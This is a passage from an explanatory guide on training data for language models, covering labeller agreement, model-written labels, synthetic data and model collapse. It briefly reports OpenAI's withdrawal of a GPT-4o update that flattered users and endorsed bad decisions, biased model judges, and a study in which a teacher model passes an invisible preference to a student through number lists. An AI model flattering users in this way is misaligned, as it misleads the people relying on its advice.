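Fine-tuning needs so little text that licensing is rarely the largest expense. At the HarperCollins rate of $5,000 a book, ten textbooks would cost $50,000, less than a tenth of the labelling budget in the worked example. Even at $10 a book, though, the text would cost about a thousand times as much as the computation for one pass over it with an 8-billion-parameter model.

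### Measuring agreement between labellers

Developers usually check labels by having two people label the same examples. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors sort 100 messages from patients into urgent and not urgent. Each marks 10 as urgent, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance, both would say "urgent" 1% of the time and "not urgent" 81% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The two doctors agree on only 5 urgent messages, and each marks 5 that the other doesn't. If each had marked half the messages as urgent, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

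People tend to agree only moderately on which of two chatbot answers is better. In the LIMA study, pairs of crowd workers agreed 82% of the time and pairs of the paper's authors 78%, counting half a point when only one of the pair called a tie. Choosing at random among the two answers and a tie would score 56%, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55. The team measured agreement on only 50 examples, too few to show whether the crowd workers were more consistent than the authors.

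### Error or honest disagreement

Labellers may disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because the question has more than one reasonable answer. If a labeller misreads a dosage, better guidelines, a second look or adjudication can fix the label. But when two doctors disagree about whether to send a patient with mild chest pain to hospital, both may have good reasons. Taking a majority vote then hides real uncertainty, and a model trained on the result will sound more certain than doctors are. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that some disagreements about what a sentence implies persisted however many people they asked. In such cases a developer can keep all the labels and train the model on their proportions.

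One way to tell labelling errors from honest disagreements is to show labellers each other's reasons and let them revise their answers. This should remove most of the errors and leave the honest disagreements. The process is slow, so it suits a sample better than a whole dataset.

The choice of labellers affects the result even when they agree. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had people rate how toxic posts were and asked about their beliefs. Labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A group who all shared these views could agree closely and so have a high kappa. Agreement measures consistency, so only an outside standard or a more varied group of labellers can reveal a shared bias.

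### Labels from models

A model can label text for much less than people cost. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by topic, stance and relevance. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, and each label cost less than $0.003. The correct answers came from trained research assistants, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT was better than experts. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it, so data bought from crowd workers may not be entirely human work.

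Training on labels from a model can work about as well as training on human labels. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one model to summarise posts using human preferences between summaries, and another using a model's preferences. People preferred the first model's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time. Models can also supply the prompts. In *ALMA* (2024), a base model turned 5,000 prompts into 100 million. The team then sampled evenly across a million clusters of these prompts so that common requests wouldn't dominate.

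A model's errors are more uniform than a group of people's. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% to 79% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, but it agreed with itself almost every time. Asking it three times and taking a majority vote would therefore correct very little. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that models used as judges favoured longer answers and, depending on the model, the answer that came first.

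Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare maths answers from the model trained on LIMA's data with answers from the model trained on maths. GPT-4o chose the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24%, although the maths model was right about three times as often. The researchers used LIMA's prompt for judging general preference, so a prompt that included the correct solution would probably have produced more accurate judgments. But training a model on the preferences they collected would have taught it to write appealing wrong answers.

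The safest way to use model labels is to pay experts to check some of them. Labelling 5,000 documents with a model might cost $100, at an assumed 2 cents each. Having three experts label a random 500 of them at the worked budget's rates would cost $65,000, a tenth of the price of having them label all 5,000. If 10% of the model's labels in that sample were wrong, the developer would know the overall error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. The sample would also show whether the errors were concentrated in one kind of document, and the experts could then label every document of that kind.

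### Active learning

In active learning, a model picks the examples for people to label, usually those it is least sure about, to avoid paying for labels that would teach it nothing. *Achieving 10,000x Training Data Reduction with High-Fidelity Labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google fine-tuned models to spot adverts that broke its rules, using either 100,000 crowdsourced labels or fewer than 500 expert labels on borderline cases. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, switching to the expert labels raised agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model about half that size hardly improved.

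The comparison changed both the labellers and the choice of examples, so it doesn't show how much active learning contributed. Under the budget above, 500 examples with three expert labels each would cost $65,000. At 5 cents a label, 100,000 crowdsourced labels would cost $5,000, so the smaller dataset could easily cost more.

However, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) found in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* that active learning didn't consistently beat choosing examples at random. Examples chosen by one model could also be worse than random ones for training a different model, which matters to anyone who expects to replace the base model every few months. Active learning also tends to pick mislabelled, garbled or unanswerable examples, because models are unsure about those too.

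### Labels from users' behaviour

A service with many users gets labels almost for free from what they click, copy, correct or rate. These labels are noisy but informative. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) compared clicks on search results with people's considered judgements of those results. People tend to click whatever is near the top, so a click alone is weak evidence of a good match. But when a user skipped one result and clicked a lower one, people judged the lower one the better match about 80% of the time.

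Corrections are usually more informative than ratings. If a lawyer edits a clause that a model drafted, the edited version is a complete training example from an expert someone else is already paying. The organisation training the model still needs permission to use the edit and has to remove confidential details. The model may also learn the habits of whoever uses the tool most, since users who give up on it leave no corrections.

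Ratings can accurately reflect which answers users like and still train a model badly, because those aren't always the answers that serve users best. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse bad decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

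## Can text written by models fill the gaps?

Text written by models, usually called synthetic data, can put known facts into more useful forms, pass on what a stronger model has learned, and provide practice problems with reliable answers. It can't supply a fact that isn't in the source documents, the model that writes the text, or any program that checks it. Training on too much of it can make a model lose rare knowledge.

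### Where the new information comes from

Developers make synthetic data in four main ways:

| Method | What happens | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A model rewords an existing document, for example as questions and answers | None beyond the document, unless the model adds something of its own |
| Generation | A model writes a new document from a prompt, such as a topic | The writing model's training |
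| Distillation | A model learns to imitate the answers of another, usually stronger, model | The stronger model |
| Checked problems | A model attempts problems, and a program keeps the correct solutions | The checker |

Rewriting a text can help a model learn the facts in it, though it adds no new ones. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested this for its open model *Kimi K2* (2025). The model answered 23.8% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites of it. Nvidia's Wikipedia quiz questions for Nemotron 3 Ultra, described earlier, had a similar effect.

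Distillation gives the student model new information when the teacher model has learned more than the student. The student can imitate the teacher's written answers, as Olmo 3 does in fine-tuning, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

A model can improve by training on text it wrote itself when the answers can be checked. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and let it try again. Its accuracy on a test of common sense reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on the answers alone.

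If a model solves a problem with probability p, a check that keeps only correct solutions adds log2(1/p) bits of information per solution kept. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and about 6.6 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, though at 1% it needs 100 attempts on average to produce one correct solution. Such filtering works best in maths and programming, where solutions take little effort to check. Even there, a program that checks only the final answer will accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

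### Mixing synthetic and natural text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite Common Crawl pages, either in clear, encyclopaedic English or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters on topics from the crawl.

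In longer training runs, a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text could reach the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. Textbooks alone did clearly worse, but a mix with one-third textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. This figure is approximate because the finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. A rewriting model with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter model. The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up pages that a good filter would have removed.

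Ardalani and colleagues also found that mixtures beat either source alone, and that the best share changes with scale. Their published constants for question-and-answer rewrites give these losses:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 4.77 | 1.80 |
| One-third rewrites | 3.99 | 1.66 |
| Two-thirds rewrites | 3.63 | 1.72 |
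| Rewrites only | 3.87 | 1.71 |

The best mix is two-thirds rewrites at the smaller model size and one-third at the larger. The larger size is that of the largest Llama 3.1 model, far beyond the sizes used in the experiments. The constants also imply that pure rewrites are much better than web text, but Kang and colleagues did not find this advantage, even though the two teams share several members. The sizes of the gaps are therefore less reliable than the finding that a mixture works best.

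The best share of synthetic text can also rise with model size. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model learns to write new documents based on existing ones by training on pairs of related documents from its own corpus, without a stronger teacher. A 3-billion-parameter model did best on nearly every test with 125 billion synthetic tokens, about 12.5% of its training text. For a 6-billion-parameter model, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that about 25% worked best, but this was the largest amount tested, so the best share could be higher.

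These experiments used synthetic text instead of repeating real text. Real text was better and worth repeating more times, but each repeat helped less, so eventually a synthetic document became more useful than another repeat. Kang and colleagues compared rewrites with fresh web pages, which are a stronger baseline than repeated text.

The kind of synthetic text matters too. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data vendor DatologyAI, reports that having a model continue existing web pages helped little more than repeating those pages, while text designed to supply what the web lacks helped much more. Conversations, for example, make up only 2.7% of web text but a large part of what people use models for.

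Developers can combine rewriting with looser filtering. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this at Nvidia, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the highest-quality part of their corpus scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM-Baseline. They also changed the classifiers and rules, so the result doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

### How rare facts disappear

When each new model trains on the previous model's output, rare facts can disappear. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. The models first lose the least common parts of the original text. Later, their output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to that text.

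Suppose only one statement in a corpus of a million mentions a particular fact. A model learns the corpus's proportions perfectly and writes a million new statements, which become the next model's entire corpus. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If q is the chance that the fact has vanished after some number of generations, the chance after one more is e^(q − 1). If the original corpus mentions the fact k times, the chance that it has vanished after the same number of generations as q is q^k, because the copies descended from every one of those mentions must have disappeared.

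| Copies in the original corpus | Facts left after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 95% | 61% | 40% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 82% |
| 100 | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Chance alone causes these losses, since the models in the example make no mistakes. The surviving facts also become too common, and those that began with one copy have about six on average after ten generations. Real models add errors because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect.

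Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and repeated the process using the generated text. Performance fell over the generations. By the ninth, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a passage about jackrabbits. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

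The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Beam search tends to drop unusual wording even when a model has learned it, so the text probably lost variety faster than it would have with ordinary random sampling.

### Keeping the original text

Developers normally keep their old text when they get more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two approaches, replacing the corpus with model-written text and adding that text to the corpus. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote an equally large set of stories for training the next model.

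The loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed the same or fell when the team added them to all the earlier stories. The larger amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large corpus of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple linear model shows why. Let e be the first model's squared error. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds another e, so the error after n generations is n × e. If the datasets accumulate, the nth one makes up only 1/n of the corpus. It moves the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error:

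total error = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10e with replacement and 1.55e with accumulation.

Keeping the original text also means that no fact in the worked example can vanish completely, but some become much rarer. After ten generations, the combined corpus holds 11 million statements, and about 5% of the facts that began with one copy still have only that copy. Their share of the text has fallen by a factor of 11, possibly below the threshold at which a model learns them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on accumulated pictures of faces, which still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

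Synthetic data can still do harm when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating a lot of it can leave the final model worse than one trained only on the real data.

### How a small synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. For a simple linear model with many more examples than parameters, they derived:

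error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here d is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples, σ² is the random noise in the answers, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. More data shrinks the first term, but the second stays the same unless p falls.

The paper warns that a 1% share of model-written text can be enough, but the effect of such a share is tiny in its formula. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share adds 0.0001 to the error, and the first term doesn't fall to that level until there are 10,000 examples per parameter. With a 10% share, the first term falls to the level of the added error at 100 examples per parameter, and with a one-third share at only about 9.

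The formula covers any training data whose answers differ systematically from those used in testing, whoever wrote them. It is a good description of a teacher that repeats the same mistake, but not of accurate rewrites or checked solutions. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter language model on stories written partly by a similar model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the trained model's improvement, and the team expected this slowdown to become a plateau eventually.

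This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser's because the two teams define collapse differently. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it is an error that keeps growing over generations, while for Dohmatob and colleagues, it is an error that stops falling as the dataset grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict.

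Kang's experiments tested one generation of synthetic text, with mixed results. Training on rewritten text showed no sign of collapse, and most mixtures had a lower projected limit on loss than web text alone. Textbook-style text often did worse than web text, as the theory predicts.

### Which condition matches practice

Real training is much closer to adding model-written text to existing data than to replacing that data. Most of the Common Crawl snapshots behind Olmo 3, for example, date from before ChatGPT. The model-written text on newer pages comes from many companies' models, and people choose which output to publish and sometimes correct it, so no model trains only on its own unselected output.

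The accumulation experiments are still too optimistic in one way, because they let the training run grow with the corpus. A developer with a fixed number of training tokens has to leave out some human writing to make room for synthetic text. Quality filters could make this worse. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline was trained to recognise good text partly from model-written answers, so it may favour pages written by chatbots.

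### How much of the web models have written

The best current estimate is that 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) produced it in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by running detection software on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They corrected for the software's errors, using pages from before ChatGPT to estimate how often it wrongly flagged human writing and labelled test sets to estimate how often it missed AI text.

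The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It varies widely between kinds of page:

| Pages | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Sites ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Sites ending in .edu or .gov | About 6% |
| Most central sites, by links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

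In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share, flagging only 10% of English pages from July 2026 with one of the same detectors. Both studies sampled Common Crawl, so much of the gap probably comes from how each defines AI-edited text. Visokay's team also left out very short pages. The team's estimate covers more languages and corrects for detection errors, but a stricter definition of AI-edited text could cut it by more than half.

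The studies agree more closely on new text. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center flagged more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025. All these figures are shares of pages or sites, so the share of tokens may differ.

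There is little evidence so far that these pages have harmed large models. In 2024 the FineWeb team found that phrases typical of chatbots had become more common in recent crawls, but models trained on those crawls did no worse than models trained on older ones. That is weak reassurance now, because Visokay's growth rates imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, less than half the current level, and text from 2026 will contain a much larger share than the crawls FineWeb tested.

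Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages on the web were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, which suggests a loss of variety. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors, but they compared only 33 monthly samples, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Languages and fields with little text

Machine translation can help a model use a language that has little text. Jiayi Wang, Yao Lu and colleagues translated an English educational web corpus into nine languages, producing 1.7 trillion tokens (*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, 2025). A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this text matched or beat leading multilingual models of similar size on reasoning tests in those languages. With some additional training text, it achieved the best results yet in several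 languages, including Swahili and Welsh.

But translated text keeps the subjects of the original. A Swahili version of a page about American taxes teaches a model Swahili vocabulary and American tax law, but nothing about taxes in Tanzania. Careless translation can also crowd out original writing. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that machine translations, often poor ones, make up a large part of the web text in languages with few resources. A developer who collects more web pages in such a language may therefore get mostly flawed output from older translation programs.

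In specialised fields, synthetic text works well when it starts from real documents. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents and question-answer pairs, both generated from a fixed set of source texts. Accuracy kept rising up to 700 million synthetic tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did 4.4% better on questions about long articles than a model that could retrieve passages. In the earlier news experiment, by contrast, training on ten paraphrases of each article performed far worse than retrieval.

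The method also worked on medical records and company reports. Adding questions about unrelated texts helped too, though less than questions about the relevant texts, so some of the gain came from practice in recalling facts. An organisation with few documents can therefore get much more out of them, but a model can't learn about a case that the documents don't mention.

When one model writes training text for another without using source documents, the second model inherits the first one's gaps. For example, if the training text were Claude Opus 4.8's answers to Global MMLU questions, it would contain more than twice as many errors in Igbo as in English, and adding more of the same model's answers would mostly repeat those errors.

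A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on those numbers, and the share of its answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Reading or filtering the training text would not have revealed the preference, so a developer also needs to test the teacher for biases before using its output.
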